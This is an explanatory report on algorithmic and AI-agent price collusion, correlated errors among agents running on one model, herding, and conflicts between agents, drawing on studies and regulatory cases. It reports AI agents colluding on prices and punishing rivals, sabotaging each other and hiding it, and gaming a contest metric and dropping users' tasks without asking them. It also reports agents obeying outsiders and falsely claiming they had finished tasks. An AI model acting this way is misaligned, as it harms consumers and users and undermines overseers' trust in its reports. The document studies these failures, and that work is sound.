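Noise breaks the pattern by giving the two programs different records. In simulations with 91 possible prices and two million periods, when the observed profit had random errors of up to 0.1 either way, the median price was 0.75 and the two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 69 per cent of runs. With errors of up to 10, the median fell to 0.47 and the share of runs to 3 per cent. With programs that instead experimented at random 1 per cent of the time, the price stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 whatever the noise.

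Neither seller's model shows why the price is high. Its only variable is the seller's own price, so it cannot represent a rival, an agreement or a threat. The price rises because the two sellers' experiments are correlated, and neither program records that correlation. Like the booksellers' factor of 1.268, it depends on both programs together. Each seller's data even seem to confirm that it has chosen well. Yet in the runs with the least noise, sellers earned only 81 per cent of what they could have earned by responding best to their rivals' actual prices, and a reviewer who looked at one seller's records would not have found the shortfall.

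It is less clear how long real sellers would stay in this position. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied sellers that estimate a demand line and keep adding random changes to their prices. If the random changes stay large, prices converge to the competitive level, as the formula suggests for ρ = 0, but the constant experimenting reduces revenue. If the changes shrink over time, prices can settle almost anywhere between the competitive and the collusive level. A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its estimates earns more than one that ignores them. In their model, the only equilibrium is therefore for every seller to include them, which makes prices competitive.

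Sellers that experiment only at the start, however, can systematically end up with high prices without any punishment, as *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows. In the example, suppose both sellers try random prices averaging 0.80 for a month, estimate demand, and then fix their prices. Each treats the rival's average of 0.80 as permanent and charges 0.53. Each seller's estimate was right for the trial month but became wrong once both sellers acted on their estimates.

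### Collusion or failed learning

Economists disagree about how many of the high prices in these experiments result from collusion. Calvano and colleagues use the word only when sellers reward high prices and punish low ones, and they warn that high prices alone do not prove collusion. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak had found that short-sighted programs without memory held back output, and so raised prices, even more than programs with memory. Programs without memory cannot punish a rival for what it did earlier, so these had probably just failed to learn the best strategy. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that later critics traced seemingly collusive prices to too little exploration or to the structure of the learning rule. Asker and colleagues showed that prices can depend on whether a program also learns from what its untried prices would have earned.

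The same problem may appear in Calvano's own results. As δ fell below 0.35, where punishment should matter even less, the profit index rose slightly. The researchers think this is because δ also affects how fast the algorithms learn.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether pricing programs punish a seller for cutting its price. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compared its rival's next moves with those in the original, using the same random draws in both. A rival that follows the cut isn't necessarily punishing it, because a lower price can simply be its best reply. In the linear example, the best reply is to match a third of any cut, and in Calvano's market, by Tran and Yu's calculation, it is to match between 29 and 44 per cent. The Q-learning programs responded with a cut 1.3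 times as large as the forced one, and the seller that had cut first lost money. These programs therefore do seem to punish price cuts.

Customers pay the same high price in either case. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the view that the harm comes from the prices rather than the strategies or learning methods behind them. The two cases need different remedies, though. According to *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), the economists Brown and MacKay recommend prohibiting pricing algorithms that respond to competitors' prices. This would remove the information a program needs to punish undercutting. It would not change the behaviour of Hansen's sellers, which already do not respond to rivals' prices and would price competitively if their experiments were independent.

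Some learning programs produce neither kind of high price. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard learning methods against one another in a market with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB had reached competitive prices. UCB was the clearest exception: when both sellers used it, prices stayed 93 per cent of the way from cost to the highest allowed price, which fits what Hansen and colleagues found for the same method.

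### Evidence from real markets

Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so field studies mostly have to infer its effects from prices. The best-known example is a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). According to Lee's summary, margins rose in local markets with two competitors after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software merely helped stations judge demand, a single adopter should have benefited too. The result therefore suggests that margins rose because of how the programs interacted, but it can't show whether they punished undercutting, experimented in step or did something else.

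Prices can rise for a simpler reason if one seller reacts faster than the other. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, all sellers' prices go up. This can happen in the linear example if seller A sets its price once a day and seller B's program immediately replies with its own best price. If A knows that B will match a third of any price change, it also knows that a price cut would win fewer customers than if B's price stayed fixed. A's best price is then 0.46, and B replies with 0.42. A earns 0.146 a day and B earns 0.158, both more than the 0.144 each would earn at competitive prices.

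The evidence from Amazon is weaker. Hansen and colleagues compared the prices of the top two sellers of each of 830 popular products. The two prices were almost uncorrelated for many products and moved nearly in step for many others. The products with the steadiest demand, judging by the flow of new reviews, had more closely correlated prices, and their top sellers charged more relative to other sellers. The researchers' theory predicts both patterns, but they note that they could not observe the sellers' algorithms, demand or costs.

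Pricing software may also push prices down. Fisher, a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarizes the case made by the software's defenders (2025). Some evidence suggests that landlords' programs respond faster to market conditions, which can lower rents in a downturn. Better forecasts can also undermine a cartel, because a seller that predicts unusually high demand today has more to gain from undercutting its rivals now, but loses no more than usual when they punish it later.

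### Language-model agents

A seller can set up a large language model to price goods with a few sentences of instructions and a table of recent prices, without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. Fish and colleagues first reported on competition between two such agents in 2024. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the experiment. Two GPT-4 agents set prices in Calvano's market for 300 periods. They could not communicate, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit. Each received data from the past 100 periods and its own notes from the previous period.

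Fish and colleagues tested two wordings of the agents' instructions. The first told the agents to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, while the second encouraged exploration and mentioned that a lower price sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but much higher with the first. The researchers then restarted finished runs from an earlier point, replacing an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. Prices rose, which suggests that the notes influenced the agents' choices.

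Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a smaller effect. With the first wording, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price. With the second, only 29 per cent did, and the average price was below the competitive level. So the influence of the wording seems fairly robust, but the high prices depend on the model.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the sellers differ. They mostly used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, and set an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to look when maximising profit.

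| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
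| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this agrees with the arithmetic of tacit collusion. A short-sighted seller gains by undercutting its rival, whatever retaliation the rival threatens, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably detect a cut. The jump to 36 per cent with three agents looks odd, but adding sellers can also widen the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. In the standard market that Lee uses, the monopoly price is 31 per cent above the competitive price with two sellers and 54 per cent above it with four. If Keppo's market is roughly similar, the wider gap may explain part of the jump.

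Lee's results from October 2026 suggest that the effect of diversity is much less dependable. Four sellers used small, cheap models from four companies, with as little reasoning as each company's settings allowed. When all four used Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopoly. The figure was 72 per cent for Gemini, 24 per cent for DeepSeek and nothing for GPT, whose prices drifted so high that sellers lost customers. Mixing the models did not reduce collusion on the whole. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than one would expect from the models separately, and those that included Claude were less so. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

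The two studies vary different things, which explains part of the disagreement. Keppo's sellers differed in patience, data or learning method, while Lee gave every seller the same instructions and information. When Keppo and colleagues changed only the size of the model, collusion persisted, much as it did in Lee's mixed markets. The results for four sellers are harder to reconcile, because prices in Keppo's study were only 11 per cent above the competitive level, whereas sellers using two of Lee's models gained more than 70 per cent of the monopoly gain. How many competitors it takes to keep prices down apparently depends on which model they use.

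Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, all with the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one had written that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under competition. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how far prices were above cost and what happened when an agent undercut the others. Similar agents also tended to act alike in Anthropic's other multi-agent experiments, which may partly explain the matching prices.

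Tran and Yu tested how nine untrained language-model pricing agents responded when a rival was forced to cut its price. Only one punished the rival: GPT-5.2, given Fish and colleagues' instructions, matched the cut in full. Many of the others followed crude rules. When the researchers multiplied every amount of money by ten, which should make no difference, one model's prices went from well above the monopoly level to just below it. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment partly because each agent's price tended to follow its rival's, but this also happens when sellers simply choose the most profitable price given their rival's.

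Systems that earn similar profits can also follow different strategies. Tran and Yu trained a small model against two kinds of opponent. One copied the model's last price, and the model learned to keep its price high without punishing anyone. The other undercut the model, which learned to match the cuts. When the researchers paired each trained model with a copy of itself, both pairs earned about 96 per cent of the monopoly gain. Only the second pair would have punished a cheater, and only in four of nine training runs. A newcomer that cut its price would therefore do well against the first pair and might well lose money against the second, but it could not have told the pairs apart by their past profits.

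How a firm connects the model to the market also affects prices. Bichler and his co-authors gave some agents the full price history and asked for a new price every period. These agents kept prices high even when products were identical, which is when competition is strongest. Other agents received a summary of their own past profits and chose a set of probabilities over prices every 25 periods. When two of these agents competed with each other, they moved towards competitive prices. In some markets with one agent of each type, one set a high price and the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost without settling down. A reviewer who inspected only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

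Garra also tested some remedies. Adding a warning to the instructions lowered prices but left many above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, even with the wording that had produced the highest prices. Adding a third seller that priced at random had the strongest effect.

### Traders who hold back, and traders who start bubbles

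Speculators with private information face a similar choice. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth more than its price. Each wants to buy a lot, but buying raises the price for both, so they earn more if both hold back. In the version Tran and Yu analysed, two traders acting as a cartel would each order about a quarter less than competing traders and earn 12.5 per cent more.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that reinforcement-learning traders can reach collusive profits without agreement, communication or intent. They identified two mechanisms, which the slides of a talk by Goldstein (2026) label "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". In the first, prices contain little noise, so the programs can detect when somebody has traded too heavily and punish it by trading more aggressively themselves.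 In the second, prices contain a lot of noise, and a large order sometimes loses money by chance. The program then lowers its estimate of what such orders earn and stops placing them, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Tran and Yu's test supports the second mechanism more clearly than the first. In a noisy market, Q-learning traders moved 86 per cent of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour. But when the researchers made one of them trade more, the other did not react, and the deviation was profitable. Letting the programs learn from orders they had not placed removed the effect. When there was little noise, the other trader did react, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable.

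Holding back makes a market less liquid and its prices less informative. Programs that plan ahead may do more damage. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* summarises simulations in which speculators trade alongside trend-chasers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. If the trend-chasers' buying adds a further 80 per cent of each rise, an initial rise of $1 eventually grows to $5. The speculators learned to exploit this without communicating. According to Goldstein's slides, they buy aggressively together, which creates a bubble, and then sell together, which ends it in something like a crash.

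This result has so far been shown only in simulated markets. If it holds in real ones, it connects collusion with the amplification seen in the May 2010 flash crash. The trend-chasers amplify price moves through a feedback loop, and the speculators profit from starting that loop.

### Collusion without an agreement

Under American competition law, collusion is generally illegal only if there is an agreement. Two owners who agree to charge 0.80 break the law, but if their programs arrive at that price separately, there is no agreement to prove. This problem predates pricing programs, since people can also collude tacitly. Hansen's sellers are a harder case because neither responds to the other. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* mentions a proposal to certify that each seller's program behaves competitively on its own. Such a check could catch these sellers only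 if the examiner knew the rival's prices, since nothing in the sellers' own records would look wrong.

The best-known American case was easier to bring because the competitors shared a supplier, RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025), by the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin, explains that the Justice Department accused the company of using private data from competing landlords to align their rents. RealPage and the department announced a settlement in November 2025, which Fortune (2025) reported involved no damages and no admission of wrongdoing. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

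Under the settlement terms reported in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned the prices of competing users. Morris, Manning & Martin thought landlords could continue mostly as before. But the terms reduce the flow of information that makes undercutting easy to detect, and Keppo's result for unequal data suggests that this can matter. They don't stop separate programs from using public prices to learn to collude.

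Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. A federal court in Tennessee approved the settlements in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and according to the official settlement site, the court has not decided who was right (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). Nine states have separately obtained $7 million from the landlord LivCor (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). Because these cases settled, they give little guidance on how a court would judge pricing software that involved no shared private data.

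In October 2025 California and New York also passed statutes on shared pricing algorithms. California's covers all industries and concerns algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It applies when such an algorithm is part of an illegal agreement or when somebody coerces others into adopting the recommended price. New York's covers residential rents. Both are aimed at arrangements like the one alleged against RealPage, in which competitors rely on a common tool. Two shops that separately give the same language model similar instructions are harder to classify, because they share a supplier but may never have exchanged data or agreed on anything.

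## Groups of AI agents: identical choices and misread intentions

Two shops that set prices with the same language model may charge the same amount without communicating. Agents based on language models also write software, share computers and advise investors, and there too they can all make the same choice at the same moment. This is *monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model, data or method, so their choices and errors coincide. Agents with conflicting tasks may also mistake one another's ordinary work for an attack and retaliate.

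### Errors that do not average out

Suppose 100 investment agents each estimate the value of a share, and each estimate has a random error with standard deviation *s*. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out in the average. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average of *N* errors is

s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

To derive this, add up the covariances of all N² ordered pairs and divide by N². Each error paired with itself contributes s², and each of the other N(N − 1) pairs contributes rs². Adding agents shrinks (1 − r)/N, but *r* stays the same however many there are. With *s* = 1, the standard deviation of the average error is:

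| Correlation r | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Most independent agents the group can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.7 |

Suppose also that each agent buys 1,000 shares for every unit of positive error and sells 1,000 for every unit of negative error. For 100 agents to sell at least 100,000 more shares than they buy in a day, their average error must be −1 or lower. If their errors are independent, an average of −1 is ten standard deviations from the mean, and a day that extreme practically never happens. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, an average of −1 is only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, and with normally distributed errors such a day happens about once in 28.

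Each agent's own orders vary by the same amount in both cases, so a reviewer who tests a single agent can estimate *s* but learns nothing about *r*. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) makes a similar point about trading programs, which can each pass an audit and still be dangerously fragile together if their strategies respond to the same market factors.

### What copies of one model choose

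In the experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, which included the pricing game, some agents also made identical choices. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started building a computer game together at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared store of code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

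According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their underlying model, the software that connects it to its tools, and the information they have been working with. When these are nearly the same, the agents act in nearly the same way, even if they have a huge range of options.

Duplicate demands on a limited resource can do more harm than a duplicate branch name because they can stop nearly all work. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. At 30 requests a second each, 22 such programs could send 2.4 million requests in about an hour.

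This can happen even if no agent misjudges anything. Checking often helps an agent catch a free slot if the others check rarely. When all of them check often, none gains an advantage and the requests clog the system. Visitors to the El Farol bar had the same problem, but in Arthur's simulation they avoided it because they used different rules, and copies of one model may lack that variety.

Agents don't always duplicate one another, however. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and a shared forum for coordinating. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. With one model, Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws. Separate agents with assigned search areas found 21, of which the coordinated group also found 12. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the coordinated group used about four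 times as much computation and could search more widely. In the areas that both searched, the cost per flaw was similar.

The agents searching for flaws may have varied their work because a separate agent accepted only new findings, so repeating another agent's work earned no credit. A forum alone doesn't explain the variety. In another experiment, Anthropic let agents communicate and told them to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

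### Following the crowd

Members of a group can also make the same choice because they imitate one another. Suppose investors decide in turn whether to buy, each with a private clue that is right 70 per cent of the time, and everyone sees the earlier decisions. If the first two buy, the third should buy even if their own clue is against it, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that should also buy, whatever their own clue. Economists call this an *information cascade*. If the investment is bad, there is a 9 per cent chance that the first two clues both favour it, in which case every investor buys it.

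In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models behave this way. (These are two economists in the Federal Reserve system, not the Hansen and Lee of the pricing experiments.) They repeated a laboratory study by Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in which 32 finance professionals traded on private clues while watching the market. They gave similar instructions to four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon and averaged the results.

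Across versions of the experiment, the models followed their private information in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. Cascades accounted for 0 to 9 per cent of the models' decisions and about 20 per cent of the professionals'. When the models ignored their private information, they tended to trade against the market.

The models relied too much on their own clues, and ignoring the useful information in other people's trades sometimes led them to worse decisions. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models entered cascades when doing so was profitable, though they remained reluctant to herd. The researchers regard this guidance as a stand-in for the extra training that a financial firm would probably give its models, so the behaviour of the unguided models may be weak evidence of how agents in actual use behave.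 *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also treats the evidence as mixed. It adds that whether herding is rational doesn't matter to anyone guarding against extreme losses, because rational and irrational herding both add to the risk.

The larger limitation is that Hansen and Lee studied imitation. Participants in their experiment had private clues, whereas thousands of agents that use one model to read the same news may have none. Each agent could act on its own reading of the news, without copying the others, and still sell at the same moment as they do. The researchers say they did not study this kind of monoculture.

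One of their variations shows how a shared bias might stay hidden. When green meant the asset was probably valuable and red meant it probably wasn't, the models did about as well as before. With the colours swapped, they made very few rational decisions. A reviewer who tested only the usual colours would have missed this problem, which could affect many agents at once.

Groups of agents can also discuss a choice and still miss facts that only some of them know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. After a discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 voted for the right option in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes, while groups running on the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts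 was nearly always right, so the groups that chose wrongly did so mainly because they failed to share or use what their members knew. Anthropic notes that groups of people do much the same: they go over what everybody already knows, and a member with a contrary fact doesn't mention it or gives up once the others agree.

### A model of automated wealth management

The harm from monoculture depends on which part of the decision the agents have in common. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. An agent's view of each share comes partly from a component common to all language models, partly from its own provider's model and partly from its client's circumstances. Automatic risk rules then adjust what it holds. In the standard version, half the agents sell when volatility rises above a target, and 30 per cent halve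 their exposure after a loss of more than 15 per cent.

One provider accounts for about 80 per cent of AI chatbot use, and Kohli estimates that nearly half of the variation in a model's views is common to all providers. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.49 between two agents' views. By the variance formula, a very large number of such agents is equivalent to only about two independent investors (1 ÷ 0.49). Even if use were divided evenly among very many providers, that number would rise only to 3.5.

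Surprisingly, sharing a view did not make market-wide selling worse in the simulation. Agents mostly used their views to move money from one share to another, so a shared view crowded them into the same shares without much changing the total they had invested. The selling came from the risk rules, because all the agents measured risk in the same way and many responded to the same rise in volatility.

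When agents managed 5 per cent of the market, their trading pushed the share index down by at least 1.4 per cent in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. When they managed 15 per cent, it fell by at least 2.2 per cent. These falls were about one and a half to two times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that has the same views but reviews each client once a month. This comparison is quite uncertain, though. At a 5 per cent share, the estimated ratio is 1.82, plus or minus 0.79, so the true difference could be very small.

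Kohli's agents were dangerous mainly because they responded to the same signal at the same time. Their reactions to one another seem to have contributed little to these falls. Even in a harsher version, where the risk rules applied to every agent and price impact was stronger, the estimated loop gain was only 0.06 with agents managing 20 per cent of the market. At that gain, a disturbance that starts at 1 grows to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.06), or about 1.06. In May 2010, by contrast, the fund's program probably sped up because of trading that its own sales had set off.

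Diversifying the providers changed the worst-case selling by only 0.2 per cent. Kohli reduced it by 63 per cent, at no measurable cost to clients, by varying the settings for the risk rules, spreading sales over several days and putting a brake on the agents' combined trading.

Having several providers does help if one of them makes a mistake. Kohli fed false pessimism into the agents' views for five days. When it affected only one provider, the resulting fall in the index depended on that provider's share of the agents:

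| Agents affected | Largest fall in the index |
|---|---|
| One provider serving 10% of agents | 0.19% |
| One provider serving 40% of agents | 0.67% |
| One provider serving 80% of agents | 1.05% |
| All providers | about 1.2% |

When the error reached every provider, as a corrupted news feed might, splitting the agents among ten equal providers made almost no difference.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. The fast crash of 2020 became about 8.6 percentage points deeper, but the long decline of 2008 was about 1.5 points shallower because the agents sold early and began buying back before the market reached its lowest point.

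The main finding depends on the assumption that agents' views are mostly about which shares to hold. If a widely used model led its agents to decide that clients should hold cash instead, that shared view would itself cause selling across the market. Concentration mattered a great deal in the test with false pessimism, which is close to this case.

### How much autonomy financial firms give agents

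Few agents currently have the authority to act as Kohli's do. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the British financial system, considered such agents in November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee was concerned that many agents might react to similar information and move deposits and investments so quickly that banks and regulators would have little time to respond. This could happen even if each agent did what its owner intended. The committee judged that agents still had only a limited role in the system's essential functions.

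In October the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, had published a survey of how firms used AI. Business Quarter gives these figures for agents (a firm could report more than one level):

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
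| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, so 2 per cent is roughly two firms. The number of respondents comes from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article drawing on *Financial Times* reporting. Fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to execute trades within the next year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI make trading decisions.

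Firms may therefore have several years to prepare for autonomous trading, or much less time. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, also thought trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but warned this could change quickly (Breeden, in *Agents of change*). The Bank is studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets, in a collaboration called Project Logos.

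However, firms already share suppliers. The Chinese article reports that outside companies provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and that 79 per cent of the supplier relationships firms reported for cloud services and computing power were with just three suppliers. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. Such a firm can measure how often its own system makes mistakes, but it has little basis for estimating how many other firms would make the same mistake on the same day.

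### Three agents and one program

Differences in agents' instructions can also cause problems. Anthropic tested this with a scenario based on something it had seen in real use. Three agents running on the same model each had to rewrite a program on a shared machine in a different programming language. Their instructions were incompatible, and at first none knew the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model and watched each group for four hours.

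When one agent put its version in place, doing so interfered with the others' work. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. Although nobody had told them to harm one another, they used increasingly aggressive means to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, and some disguised what they were doing.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a misreading can arise. Suppose an agent finds its work undone and considers only two explanations: an intruder undid it, or nobody is interfering and a fault undid it. Before seeing the damage, the agent put the chance of an intruder at 10 per cent. An intruder would undo the work 90 per cent of the time, and without one, a fault would undo it 5 per cent of the time. The agent should then conclude that there is a 67 per cent chance of an intruder.

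Suppose the agent also allows a 30 per cent chance that a colleague has conflicting instructions and would undo the work as often as an intruder would, leaving a 60 per cent chance that nobody is interfering. The same evidence now gives a 23 per cent chance of an intruder and a 69 per cent chance of a colleague. The first calculation went wrong only because it left out the possibility of a colleague with conflicting instructions.

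If the agent retaliates, its colleagues see something that looks much more like an attack, and their defences seem to confirm the first agent's suspicion. A forecast of hostility can thus make itself true, as in a bank run. A forecast that the others will cooperate can also make itself true, if it leads the agent to write to them before retaliating.

Anthropic counted a run as settled by *force* if an agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and by *truce* if all agreed on a resolution. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and Anthropic says these models escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. That is about 118 of 120, so the true rate of outcomes other than a truce under the same conditions could plausibly be from about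 0.2 to 6 per cent.

In many of the successful runs with different models, the agents left one another messages, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. But agents can do harm before they reach a truce. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce.

Some groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one contest, the agent writing in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up their users' tasks. The three instructions conflicted, so at least two could not be carried out, but the agents decided which ones without asking the users who had given them.

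### Too little trust and too much

An agent that trusted everybody would avoid these fights but be easy to deceive. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scripted sources. One source lied some of the time, and the agent had to notice that its reports contradicted the others. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Making agents more suspicious of everyone might help them in this test, but it would probably worsen the conflicts over the shared program. It might also lead a group to dismiss the one member with the decisive fact.

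*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes AI agents that often trusted the wrong people. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to break a handful of agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own machines. The researchers describe eleven cases, including agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. One agent disabled its own email program at an outsider's request, to protect a secret the outsider had told it. In several cases, agents said they had finished a task when they had not. Another agent that relied on such a report would be planning from false information.

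The study shows that these failures can happen, but the researchers did not try to estimate how often. They also gave the agents unusually broad permissions and ignored security advice for the software they used. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study provides less evidence about how agents behave when left to deal with one another.

### Mixed groups and more capable models

Most of these experiments ran all their agents on a single model, often with the same instructions and starting at the same time. The agents were therefore probably more alike than they would be in ordinary use, where Anthropic expects more variety because agents will have different histories and will not all run on its models. Shapira and colleagues used two models, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but all the agents on each chat server ran on the same one, so even this study had fairly little mixing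 of models.

Different models can also produce similar outputs. Kohli cites a study in which two leading models' measurements of sentiment in texts had a correlation of 0.78. Part of that agreement may reflect accuracy, since two accurate models would also agree. Predicting how often both models will be wrong together requires the correlation between their errors, but a rush of orders depends on how correlated their choices are, and that correlation can be high even when the models are right.

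Mixing models could ease conflicts or make them worse. A truce in Anthropic's test required all three agents to agree, so a single agent that kept escalating could prevent one. The 98 per cent figure applies to three copies of Mythos 5 and doesn't show what would happen if one copy shared the machine with two copies of Opus 4.6. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion in Lee's pricing experiments, which is a reason not to guess from single-model results.

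Newer models generally did better in Anthropic's tests, but sometimes by avoiding joint work. In one experiment, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but completed few of them, and many of the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, had a high completion rate while also doing real work on shared files, though its games were bad, as were those of the other models.

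Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor good behaviour by each agent on its own guarantees coordination. Its results fit that view, but newer models differ from older ones in training as well as ability, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. Greater ability may also make monoculture worse. Kohli cites research by Ross and colleagues in which leading models' behaviour became more correlated as their capability increased. Better models might then settle their conflicts more often but also make more of their mistakes together.

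## Whether a plan can be reviewed on its own

Agents that behave well alone can still crowd, copy or work against one another, so a reviewer has to decide what to check before approving one agent's plan. Two proposals for using powerful AI safely depend heavily on such a reviewer. One separates the systems that write plans from those that judge them and those that carry them out. The other requires a mathematical guarantee that a plan is safe, given an explicit model of the world. Both mainly address the danger from the system under review and need additions when other systems are also making plans.

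### Separating planners from reviewers

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposed the *open agency model* as an alternative to a single powerful AI agent that forms its own plans, possibly in secret, and acts on them. In an open agency, several AI models each propose plans for a task that people have set. Other systems criticise and compare the proposals, and people use their advice to choose one. Different agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while monitoring systems report the results so that people can revise the plan. A very capable model could fill any of these roles. Dividing the work provides protection because no single system both writes a plan and carries it out unobserved. In a later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), Drexler adds that the components are unlikely to collude because they have opposing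 roles.

The planners inside an agency compete to have their plans chosen, and the losing plans never take effect. Planners outside the agency carry out their own plans at the same time, and the agency's critics never see those plans. Drexler says little about these outsiders, except that preventing catastrophe may take "a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve".

To fill this gap, the critics would have to ask who else is acting on the same market, network or machine, and how those others might respond. They would also have to look at how the agency revises its plans. An agency that adjusts its plans to the results it sees has a reaction rule, and two agencies that watch the same results can overcorrect together, as the two traffic services did.

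### Checking a plan against a model of the world

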